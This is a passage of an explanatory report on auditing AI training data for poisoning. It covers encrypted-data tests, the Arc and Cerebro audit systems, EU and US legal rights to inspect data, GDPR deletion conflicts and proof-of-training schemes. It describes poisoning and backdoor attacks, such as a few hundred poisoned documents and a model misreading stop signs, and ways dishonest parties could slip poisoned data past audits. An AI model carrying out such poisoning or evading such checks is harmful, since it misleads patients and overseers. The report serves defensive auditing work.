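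Stronger cryptography does not solve this problem. A "semi-honest" protocol protects the data from parties that try to learn what they can, but only if every party follows the rules. A "malicious" protocol also withstands parties that break the rules. When Zheng and colleagues trained a simple model, the malicious version was up to 61 times slower with one kind of protocol and up to 3,300 times slower with another. But Chen, Sotiraki and colleagues (2021) point out in the first version of *HOLMES* that even with malicious protocols, a party can manipulate its own input to bias or poison the result. An auditor should ask which kind of protocol a network uses and, separately, what checks the inputs.

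### Testing hidden data before training

The later version of *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) lets parties run statistical tests on one another's data without seeing the data. The tests can check whether every age falls in a plausible range, whether two hospitals' averages match, or whether the mix of ages, jobs and education resembles that in a national census.

The order of the steps prevents a party from adjusting its data to pass the tests. Every party loads its data before any party reveals which tests it wants. If a party fakes a connection failure to start again, it has to use the data it loaded the first time. Each party then uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove statistics about its own data to each of the others. A test that combines several datasets finishes with a small multi-party computation. This is much faster than running everything jointly, because most of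 the work involves only one party's records.

Running all the tests on 82,376 customer records from two banks took 29 seconds. A single test of the combined distribution of age, job, marital status and education took 22 of those seconds. Running the same tests on this dataset entirely in multi-party computation took at least 77 times as long.

The tests are good at detecting broad problems but would miss most poisoned data. Chang and colleagues altered simulated data record by record, changing each value by the smallest possible step. The data failed tests of the overall distribution once about 5 per cent of the records were wrong, tests of the average at about 10 per cent, and tests of the spread at about 13 per cent. Cruder changes would probably be detected at lower percentages. But in Abtahi and colleagues' example, 250 poisoned images in a million make up 0.025 per cent of the data,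 about 200 times less than the most sensitive test needed to detect a problem.

Someone also has to choose the tests, because HOLMES does not specify them. Each test reveals whether the data passed, so a party that can keep running tests can learn more than it should. For example, it could test whether a drug's average effectiveness is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes. Chang and colleagues suggest allowing only tests from an approved list or limiting how many can be run.

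### Examining one party's inputs after training

Zheng and colleagues' system, Cerebro, can release a finished model only if it passes agreed tests, such as reaching a minimum accuracy on each party's hidden test data. If the model fails, the parties receive only zeros. Such a test took a little over four minutes with 27,000 training records, but a backdoored model would usually pass it.

Cerebro therefore also allows audits after the model's release. In Zheng and colleagues' example, several carmakers each sign a commitment to their data, then jointly train a model to recognise objects. The training program checks that the data match the commitments. The model later mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, so the auditor runs a separate two-party computation with each carmaker, in which the carmaker enters its data again. If the data match the commitment, the computation searches them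 for images similar to the misread sign, and the auditor sees the result but not the images.

Because each computation has only two parties, the auditor knows whom to blame if it fails. Cerebro treats a carmaker that is offline or stops the computation as malicious. All the carmakers have to trust the auditor to follow the protocol and not to collude with any of them.

Checking a commitment under encryption can take much longer than creating it. For 27,000 records with 23 values each, creating and signing the commitment took 24 seconds. Checking it took about 4.5 days with a simple method and 2.23 hours with one that checks many values together. Cerebro also examines each dataset separately, which makes it hard to work out how several parties' data combined to produce a particular prediction.

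### Arc: from a bad prediction back to the data

Lycklama and colleagues designed a system called Arc that connects the training data, the model and each prediction. An audit starts with a prediction that somebody has reason to question, such as a missed cancer or a refused loan. Arc works in three phases, which can be years apart.

1. **Training.** Each data owner commits to its dataset and enters the data as shares. The computers check that the two match, train the model, and commit to the model and to the random numbers used in training. The computers and the data owners sign the full list of commitments.
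2. **Prediction.** A client, such as a clinic, submits a scan. The computers check that the model's owner has supplied the committed model. The client gets the prediction and a receipt, which contains the earlier commitments and signatures together with new commitments to the scan and the prediction.
3. **Audit.** The client presents the receipt and chooses an audit function. The client, the model's owner and the data owners all enter their original inputs again as fresh shares. The computers check every input against the receipt, run the function and reveal only its result to the client.

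The random numbers matter because they determine the order of the training examples, and someone who controls that order can influence the model.

Supplying the inputs again removes the need to preserve old shares or keep the training computers running. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, the client's receipt was 720 bytes per prediction, regardless of the size of the model and dataset. Cerebro-style commitments would have required 11 gigabytes for the largest model they tested. A regulator needs a receipt to start an audit, but could get one from an affected patient or by requesting a prediction itself.

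### The consistency check

The difficult part is checking quickly that an owner has entered the same data as before. Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the data (3, 1, 4) become 3*z* + *z*² + 4*z*³. The owner commits to this polynomial before training. If the owner enters (3, 1, 5) at the audit, the polynomial is instead 3*z* + *z*² + 5*z*³.

1. Once the owner has entered the data, the parties choose a random value for *z*, for example 2.
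2. The computers evaluate the polynomial using their shares and reveal the answer, 6 + 4 + 40 = 50.
3. The owner has to prove that the committed polynomial also equals 50 when *z* is 2. But its value is 6 + 4 + 32 = 42, so the proof fails.

The second step is fast because it uses only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which the computers can do without exchanging messages. The owner cannot prepare altered data that will pass, because it doesn't know *z* in advance. Two different polynomials built from *d* numbers can agree at no more than *d* values of *z*, and Arc chooses *z* from more than 10⁷⁵ possibilities. Even for a dataset of a billion numbers, the chance of a false match is below one in 10⁶⁶.

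Revealing 42 would leak a little about the data, so the owner first adds a secret random number and also commits to that number. If the random number is 17, the honest answer becomes 59, and nobody else can recover 42.

The version of the check that Lycklama and colleagues tested relies on a secret number, which someone generates once and must then destroy. Anyone who kept it could forge matches, though they could not use it to read the data. An auditor may be asked to generate this number, or several parties can generate it together so that none of them knows it.

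If an input does not match, Arc identifies the party that supplied it. The signatures prevent a dishonest client from forging a receipt that incriminates an honest hospital. A party might instead sabotage the audit by making the computation fail. The computers run a fast protocol first and, if it fails, repeat the audit with a slower one that identifies the saboteur. The commitments ensure that both runs use the same inputs.

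A hospital that committed to poisoned records and enters the same records again will pass the check, so the audit function has to detect them.

### Attributing a prediction to records or to an owner

Arc can trace a bad prediction to individual training records. It compares the queried scan with every record, using the model's numerical descriptions of them, then calculates how much each record would contribute if a simple classifier made the prediction from the most similar records. A formula gives these contributions directly, so the computers do not have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different record each time.

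This method scores a simplified stand-in for the model, so a high score can suggest a cause but can't prove it. The descriptions may also be unreliable, because Arc would be using ones from the suspect model, and Dey and Islam found that a poisoned model's descriptions were almost useless for finding wrong labels.

Arc can also trace a prediction to a data owner. The computers make the model "unlearn" one hospital's data through a few rounds of further training, then repeat this for each of the other hospitals. If the model no longer misreads the scan after unlearning hospital C's data, those data probably contributed to the mistake.

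Attribution to owners reveals less than attribution to records because it gives one score per hospital and doesn't single out particular patients' scans. An auditor can therefore start with the hospitals, then ask someone already allowed to read hospital C's records to look through them. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (2022) had already proposed tracing faults to the responsible party in this way. Lycklama and colleagues published timings only for attribution to records, so a network that prefers the more private option should measure how long it takes before relying on it.

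### What encrypted training and auditing cost

Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc's check with commitments based on an ordinary cryptographic hash function and with Cerebro's type of commitment. The table shows the time for one pass through the training data.

| Model | Private training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by Cerebro's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
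| Handwritten digits, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Photographs, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Language model, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc adds about 0.1 per cent to the language model's training time, so if private training is practical, making it auditable is too. The obstacle is the training itself, which takes 40 passes, or about 25 days, for the photograph model. The figure for the language model is an extrapolation and covers only fine-tuning on 2,500 examples.

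These times also reflect favourable conditions, with semi-honest protocols and three computers on one local network. Hospitals in different cities would have slower connections and might want protection against cheating. Lycklama and colleagues did not test the language model under those conditions because training it was beyond the state of the art. Their three-computer design also assumes that no two operators collude.

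Arc's relative overhead is much larger for predictions. Its checks took at least ten times as long as the predictions, although they finished in between a few seconds and a few minutes. That delay is acceptable for a cancer scan but too long for a chatbot.

### How large a model can be by 2026

Researchers have since fine-tuned larger models under encryption, mostly by training a small LoRA add-on to a public model. *VeilTune* (2026) describes what appears to be the first system to fine-tune a pretrained language model with backpropagation, the standard training method, entirely in multi-party computation. The system fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. On four tasks with few training examples, its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. Earlier systems either revealed intermediate results to the data's owner or, like *SecP-Tuning*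 (2025), avoided backpropagation.

Researchers have used homomorphic encryption to fine-tune a larger model, but only by having the data's owner do part of the work. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B. Remote computers did most of the calculations on encrypted data, while the owner directed the training from an ordinary machine. This makes auditing easier, because a single owner holds all the private data in readable form and can show them to the auditor.

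Models trained without the owner's help are much smaller. *Felid* (2026) reports fine-tuning a two-layer language model at 650 seconds per batch of 16 examples, eight times faster than earlier work. *ReBoot* (2025) trains simple neural networks this way and notes that most previous studies dealt with even simpler models or only the last layer of a network. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates that fully encrypted fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take about 4,455 seconds per example on one high-end processor. At that rate, one pass through a modest dataset of 8,551 sentences would take more than 14 months.

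An auditor is therefore much more likely to encounter a private add-on to a public model than a large language model trained from scratch under encryption. If the developer releases the add-on, the auditor can compare the model's behaviour with and without it, as Sun and colleagues did when they looked for poisoning in fine-tuned models. But some protocols, including SecP-Tuning, are designed to keep the fine-tuned parameters secret too, so the auditor may have neither the data nor the finished model to examine.

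### What can prevent an audit

Arc requires each data owner to keep its exact dataset, and to take part when asked, for as long as anyone might want an audit. Even the order of the records matters, since (1, 3, 4) gives 46 at *z* = 2 instead of 42. A hospital that deletes one patient's record, perhaps because the law requires it, would fail the check, and Arc would identify it as the party at fault. A network could commit to records in small batches, so that a deletion would affect only one batch, and keep a signed log of lawful deletions.

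If a hospital has closed or refuses to take part, the computers can't complete an audit that needs its data, even if the hospital has been identified as the uncooperative party. The members' contract should therefore specify who keeps a departing member's data and the penalty for refusing an audit.

The parties also fix the list of permitted audit functions in advance, and Arc rejects requests for any other function. This stops an auditor from obtaining patients' records by requesting a function that outputs them. But an auditor who later learns of a new kind of attack cannot look for it unless the parties agree to extend the list. The auditor also cannot browse the data and follow up on whatever looks odd. The AI monitor that found poisoned conversations in Lamerton and Roger's experiments could in principle run under encryption, but a capable monitor would probably be far too slow.

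An audit's result can also leak private data, and Lycklama and colleagues advise considering this when choosing which functions to permit. If a client submits a known patient's scan and one training record scores exceptionally high, the client may be able to infer that the patient's data were in the training set. A network can reduce this risk by limiting how many audits each client may request, and by allowing attribution to records only after attribution to owners has pointed to a particular hospital.

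## Legal rights to inspect training data and legal duties to protect it

Contracts and cryptography help an auditor only if the parties agreed to an audit in advance. Otherwise, the auditor needs a legal power to demand the data. European Union law provides several such powers, although authorities will have little chance to use the broadest one before December 2027. In the United States, the main state AI laws require developers to publish information about their models but give outsiders no general right to read the training data. Data-protection law can also require a hospital to delete a record long before anyone has a reason to inspect it.

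### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10*, the provider's data management must cover where the training data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and how staff labelled and cleaned them. The data must also suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people the system will be used on, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible.

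Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for biases and gaps in their data but does not mention poisoning. Article 15 covers poisoning by requiring, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect attempts to manipulate training data. A provider may meet the Article 10 standards with a combination of datasets, so one hospital's patients can be unusual if the combined data is balanced. In federated learning nobody holds the combined data, so the provider would need statistics from every hospital to show that it is balanced.

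Several bodies can demand evidence under the Act.

| Who can ask | Whom they can ask | What they can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Provider of a high-risk system | Training, validation and testing data | Power in force, but the high-risk duties are not |
| Notified body, which certifies products before sale | Provider that needs a certificate | The same data | Starts with the high-risk duties |
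| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Provider of a system built on its own general-purpose model, or of one within a very large online platform | Data, copies, and orders to retain data | In force |
| European Commission | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, further information, the model and its source code | In force |
| Anyone | Provider of a general-purpose model | A public summary of the training content | In force, but models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

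Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities "full access" to the datasets, where relevant and as far as their tasks require, so an authority that suspects poisoning can start with the data. They can use remote access, which could let an authority query scans without taking them out of the hospital. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have not settled the matter.

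The Act makes no exception for providers whose chosen technique prevents them from seeing the training data. Such a provider might be in breach if it could not give an authority access, or the authority might have to accept whatever access the technique allows. No court has decided this because the high-risk duties have not yet started. Article 25 requires providers to sign agreements with suppliers of tools, services and components about the technical access they need, but it does not list data. A hospital network's own contract should therefore require every member to give authorities access to its records.

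Notified bodies will probably examine medical AI before any authority does. Annex VII of the Act gives them access to the datasets on much the same terms as Article 74 gives authorities. VDE, a German technology association, describes this access as a sensitive issue under data-protection law.

### What the omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

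Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an authority probably cannot use its right to the datasets on any system until those rules apply.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A cancer model that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An auditor therefore needs to know when the first unit went on sale and what the provider has changed since. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design.

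The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. For systems it supervises, the office can request information informally or require it by formal decision. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and seal records. They can order a company to retain data, and the office can appoint outside auditors. A company that resists a formal decision faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

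The AI Office can also use these inspection powers on systems that are not high-risk. For example, it could use them on a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model, if it is checking compliance with a rule that applies to the chatbot. It cannot use them on AI in medical devices, which national authorities supervise.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task. The Act requires its provider to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required contents of this summary, which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

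The provider must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains from which it collected content, ranked by the amount collected. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also state whether it trained on its users' data. If it used synthetic training data, it must identify the general-purpose models on the market that generated it and describe any other models it used for this purpose. An auditor worried about subliminal learning can use this information to identify which teacher models to examine.

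The rest of the template is much less informative. A provider only has to state that it has licensed data from rightsholders and what type of content the data contain, and it can describe other private datasets in general terms if their names are not publicly known. It does not have to disclose the mix of sources, and it reports the amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.0000025 per cent. They could also come from the 90 per cent of websites that the provider does not have to list.

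The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people exercise their rights, including copyright, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, and the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains.

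Under Article 91, the Commission can also request the provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. According to Annex XI, that documentation should describe where the training data came from, how the provider selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources. These records would be much more useful in a poisoning investigation than the public summary. Providers of some open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation.

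Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one on the scale of the whole EU market. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Unlike Article 74, Article 92 does not mention training data. The Commission could argue that "any additional information" in Article 91 covers a sample of the data or the results of a search, but a provider could reply that the Act mentions datasets explicitly where it grants access to them. The right to inspect training data under the Act is therefore clearer for a recruitment tool than for a leading language model.

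### A deleted record and a suspected poisoning

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what training data will be left to inspect. Under its data minimisation principle, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under its storage limitation principle, the organisation may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A person can also demand erasure in certain circumstances, such as when she withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. The AI Act leaves these rules almost entirely unchanged.

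Suppose a European hospital network begins selling a cancer model in September 2028. In 2029 a patient withdraws her consent, and her hospital deletes her scan from its training archive. In 2031 doctors notice that the model misreads rare cancers, and the national authority suspects that someone poisoned the training data. The authority has a right to full access to that data, but it can no longer inspect the deleted scan.

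The hospital would have had difficulty refusing the patient's request. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data that it needs for a legal claim, but the possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak reason to keep everyone's scans. An organisation can also keep data if another law requires it to. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system reaches the market, but this documentation only has to describe the datasets, not include them. Article 74 of the Act gives authorities access to data but does not require anyone to preserve the data.

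The original scan may still be in the patient's file after the training copy is deleted, because national laws often require hospitals to keep medical records for years. The authority would need a legal basis for using the original, which would not show whether someone had changed the label on the training copy. Deleting the training copy also does not remove the scan's influence on the model. If the network retrained the model after the deletion, the auditor will need the earlier version.

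One patient's deletion request is also unlikely to remove the evidence of an attack that used hundreds of poisoned images. Bulk deletion is a greater danger, for example when a storage period ends or a hospital leaves the network. A dishonest member could even delete poisoned records and claim that the GDPR required it. The network's deletion log should therefore show how many records each hospital removed, from which batch, when and why, without naming the patients.

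### What a network may keep

| What the network keeps | Is it personal data? | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of sources, software, training dates and deletions | Mostly not, if they do not name people | Which batches went into the model, and when |
| Statistics for each hospital | Not if nobody can single out a patient | Broad changes, such as a sudden rise in one diagnosis |
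| A hash of each record | Usually, for the hospital | Whether a record produced later is the same one |
| A sealed archive of the records | Yes | Almost everything, including wrong labels |

Statistics are the easiest to keep but would miss a small number of poisoned images. They can also identify people with rare diseases. If a table shows one case of a certain cancer at a small hospital, the staff and the patient's neighbours may know who it is. The network can merge small groups or add noise, but either step makes the statistics less useful for finding poisoned images that target rare cancers.

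A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Whether a hash of personal data is itself personal data depends on who holds it and what else they can obtain. Under the GDPR, the test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A hash of a ten-digit patient number offers little protection, because there are only ten billion possibilities and a modern graphics processor could try them all in seconds. Nobody could guess an entire scan this way, but a hospital that still has the scan in the patient's record can hash it and find the match, so for that hospital the hash is personal data.

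The hashes may not be personal data for an outside auditor who holds nothing else. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way of identifying the people. An auditor without access to hospital records could rely on that reasoning, at least until the investigation begins and the hospital produces the records for comparison.

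Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents anyone from identifying the record by guessing. If the hospital then destroys the numbers, the hashes probably stop being personal data, but nobody can check records against them. Hashes are useful to an auditor because someone with a record can confirm that it matches its hash, but this also makes the hashes personal data. The network should therefore assume that the GDPR applies, give a reason for keeping the hashes and set a date for deleting them. Alternatively, it can commit to a whole batch of records with a single value, though this also has drawbacks if someone later deletes a record.

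A sealed archive preserves much more evidence but needs the strongest justification. The GDPR's public health exception to erasure can cover the safety of medical devices, but only if an EU or national law provides for such use. Another exception covers scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A company that only wants to be able to check its product later may not qualify. A network that has a legal basis should set the storage period before training, tell patients about it, and give the decryption key to someone outside the development team.

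Once an authority opens an investigation, the evidence has a definite purpose, so the exceptions for legal claims and legal duties are easier to justify. The authority should ask every member in writing to suspend routine deletion, starting with the suspect batches. The hospital can restrict a disputed record so that it stays in storage but staff can use it only for the investigation.

Auditors should not rely on the omnibus's new permission to use sensitive data, such as health records, for bias checks. The European Parliament and Council limited the permission to detecting and correcting bias, so it does not cover searching for poisoned data. Other parties may not access the data, which must be deleted once the bias has been corrected or the storage period has ended. An auditor who later reviews the bias check will therefore have to rely on the program and the results. Separate amendments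 to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case described the omnibus in 2026, so a network should check the current text before setting its storage periods.

### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. The law applies to systems that are publicly available to Californians (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Developers must disclose details including the sources of the data, when they collected it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). Like the EU's public summary, these disclosures show auditors where to look but give nobody a right to see the data.

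xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 over the state's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013). It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI claims that California would be taking its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, and that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

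In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case, which weakens the argument that no developer could comply without destroying its business. But a high-level summary reveals far less than an inspection, so a court that upholds a duty to publish summaries might still reject a duty to allow inspections.

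State laws on frontier developers, which build the most capable models, mainly address severe risks rather than training data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Neither law requires developers to publish their training data or let outside auditors inspect it.

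Illinois comes closer with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit requirement does not by itself give the auditor a right to every dataset. If the auditor's task is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the training data matter only where the framework includes commitments about them. A developer that commits to screening its data for poisoning should have to show the auditor evidence of the screening, but a developer with no commitments about its data could pass without providing any such evidence.

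### Inspection under a court's supervision

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and plaintiffs in American copyright cases have used this right to inspect training data that no AI statute would have let them see. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it inspect its training data at its San Francisco office. To protect the company's secrets, they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a secured computer without internet access, and they could not bring phones or copy the data into their notes.

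In a related case, *The New York Times* and other publishers were searching OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had provided. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased a week of their experts' work from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI disputed their account. To guard against such losses, an auditor should keep the search programs, results and logs somewhere that the developer cannot alter.

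In the same litigation, the need to preserve evidence conflicted with the deletion of user data. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. This duty ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that most of them had nothing to do with the case, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

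Chat logs record how a model behaved, and they are training data only if the developer later trains on them. Investigators looking into poisoning could still use them to find out when a behaviour first appeared and what users had typed beforehand. But removing names leaves other personal details in the conversations, so access to the logs also needs limits.

Lawsuits are a slow and narrow way to audit a model. The copyright owners were looking for their own works, and a judge can refuse a search unrelated to the claim. A patient harmed by a misdiagnosis might persuade a court to order an inspection of the scans, but only after the harm. Even then, confidentiality rules might prevent the patient's experts from warning other hospitals.

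### Auditors inside AI companies

Two leading developers have recently admitted outside evaluators voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

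OpenAI (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

"Employee-like access" and an "agreed scope" do not give evaluators a right to read all the training data. Companies often restrict sensitive datasets to the staff who need them, and an agreed scope can exclude entire datasets. Readers who rely on these evaluators' reports should find out which datasets the evaluators' staff could open, whether they could run their own searches, and whether the company refused any requests. Evaluators should mark each redaction and give the reason for it, so that readers can tell a protected trade secret from a missing finding.

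An auditor embedded in a company can investigate in ways that current privacy technology cannot. Arc runs only audit functions that the parties approved in advance, whereas an embedded auditor can notice an odd file, question the engineer who made it, and then check another dataset based on the answer. Being able to question staff can help when the cause of a behaviour lies outside the data, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. An embedded auditor can also watch training as it happens, before anyone deletes the intermediate versions of the model.

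These advantages depend on the company's consent. A company may decline to renew a voluntary agreement after an unwelcome report, whereas a regulator with a legal power can return. Evaluators who want to keep their access may also soften their criticism, even without pressure from the company. Nor does the arrangement give auditors access to data that the developer itself cannot read. An auditor working inside the company that runs a hospital network's server would still need each hospital's permission to look at its scans.

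## Proving which data were used without showing them

An auditor inside a company can read training data only where the company allows it. Where it doesn't, the developer may still be able to prove which data it used while keeping them secret. The developer has to commit to a dataset before training, so that nobody can swap it afterwards, and then show that the finished model was trained on that dataset and nothing else. Committing to the dataset is easy. Linking it to the model is much harder, and the available methods either work only on a limited scale or require the auditor to trust something on the developer's premises.

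### Fixing a dataset with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in layers, lets a developer prove that a particular document was in a dataset without handing over the whole dataset. If the developer had instead committed to the dataset by publishing a single hash of all of it, the auditor would need all the data to recalculate the hash.

Suppose a dataset contains eight documents, A to H. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, called the root, remains. The developer gives the root to a regulator before training. If an auditor later asks about document C, the developer supplies three hashes: the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E, F, G and H. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with these three in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root, without seeing any document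 except C.

Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. For 260 million documents the developer needs 28 hashes, or 896 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

To prove that a document was absent, the developer can sort the documents by hash before building the tree. If the document's hash begins with 52, and two neighbouring entries begin with 49 and 57, the document is not in the list. This works only if the whole list is in order, since a dishonest developer could otherwise put the document somewhere else. A common remedy is to use a much larger, mostly empty tree in which each document's hash determines its position, so the auditor has only one place to look.

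These proofs apply only to exact copies. Changing one comma gives a document a new hash, so proof that a poisoned document was absent does not rule out a lightly edited version. Privacy measures can also interfere with the proofs. If a hospital adds secret random numbers to its records before hashing them, an auditor can no longer work out where a suspect record would be.

### From the dataset to the model

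A Merkle root shows what data the developer had, but not what data the developer used for training. A dishonest developer could commit to a clean dataset, then add 250 poisoned documents before training.

One solution is to let somebody else do the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that trains a model for a developer, hashes the dataset, the software environment and the finished model, and signs the list of hashes. This adds almost nothing to the training time. Developers have to choose from a few approved procedures for simple models, because their own code could falsify the record. Everyone also has to trust the platform's operator, who can read the data.

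Developers of large models usually want to control their own training. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for such developers. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which examples it used between them. An auditor then repeats selected stretches of training and checks whether each one produces the next snapshot. Saving frequent snapshots of a large model takes a lot of storage. The auditor also has to tolerate small rounding differences between processors, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance.

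In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical test that needs less computation. For a short time, a language model remembers text it has just trained on better than other text, so an auditor can use snapshots of the model to check whether the declared documents left traces in the declared order. But the declared documents leave these traces even if the developer also trains on undeclared ones. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the test could not reliably detect added data.

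In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested proof-of-learning and the memory test against an attacker who knew the rules, and each failed in at least one setting. Their system measures in advance how much gradients differ when honest training is repeated on different processors, and rejects training whose gradients differ by more than that. None of the attacks they tried got past it, and the checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation. However, whoever repeats a stretch of training needs the examples used in it, and the system does not keep them private. It would suit a company that rents computers and is willing to show its data to the checkers, but not a hospital network.

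### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system repeats training steps on the developer's own computers, so the data can stay there. They designed it mainly for machine-learning research, where a team can make its model look better by secretly training on the test questions. A checking program runs alongside the training program and records every step.

1. Before the step, the checking program records a compact sketch of the model's parameters and hashes of the examples about to be used. It also hashes the optimiser's state, which consists of running averages that the training software carries from one step to the next.
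2. The training program performs the step, and the checking program records the new sketch and the new state.
3. The checking program draws a random number that depends on the record so far and on a secret. In about 1 per cent of steps, the number tells it to repeat the step with the declared training procedure and compare the results.
4. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and never uses the same signing key again.

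The developer must commit to the result of each step before it learns whether the checking program will repeat that step, so it cannot cheat only on the steps that go unchecked. It also cannot keep restarting and hoping for better luck, because an abandoned run counts as a failure. Each record must begin with the state in which the previous one ended, so removing or altering a record creates a mismatch.

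Liu and Sharma also measure the size of the declared procedure, because training data hidden in it could teach the model things that appear in none of the declared examples.

#### Parameter sketches

Storing a complete copy of a large model at every step would be far too slow. The checking program instead multiplies each row of parameters, θ, by a fixed random matrix, *Q*, and hashes the result:

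*r* = θ*Q*.

If a row contains 1,000 parameters and *Q* has 10 columns, *r* contains only 10 numbers. A secret change δ to the row leaves the sketch unchanged only if δ*Q* = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least 11 of the 1,000 parameters, or in general one more than the number of columns. The sketch also connects the record to the finished model, because an auditor who has the model can calculate its sketch and look for it in the chain.

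#### Asking whether a passage was in the data

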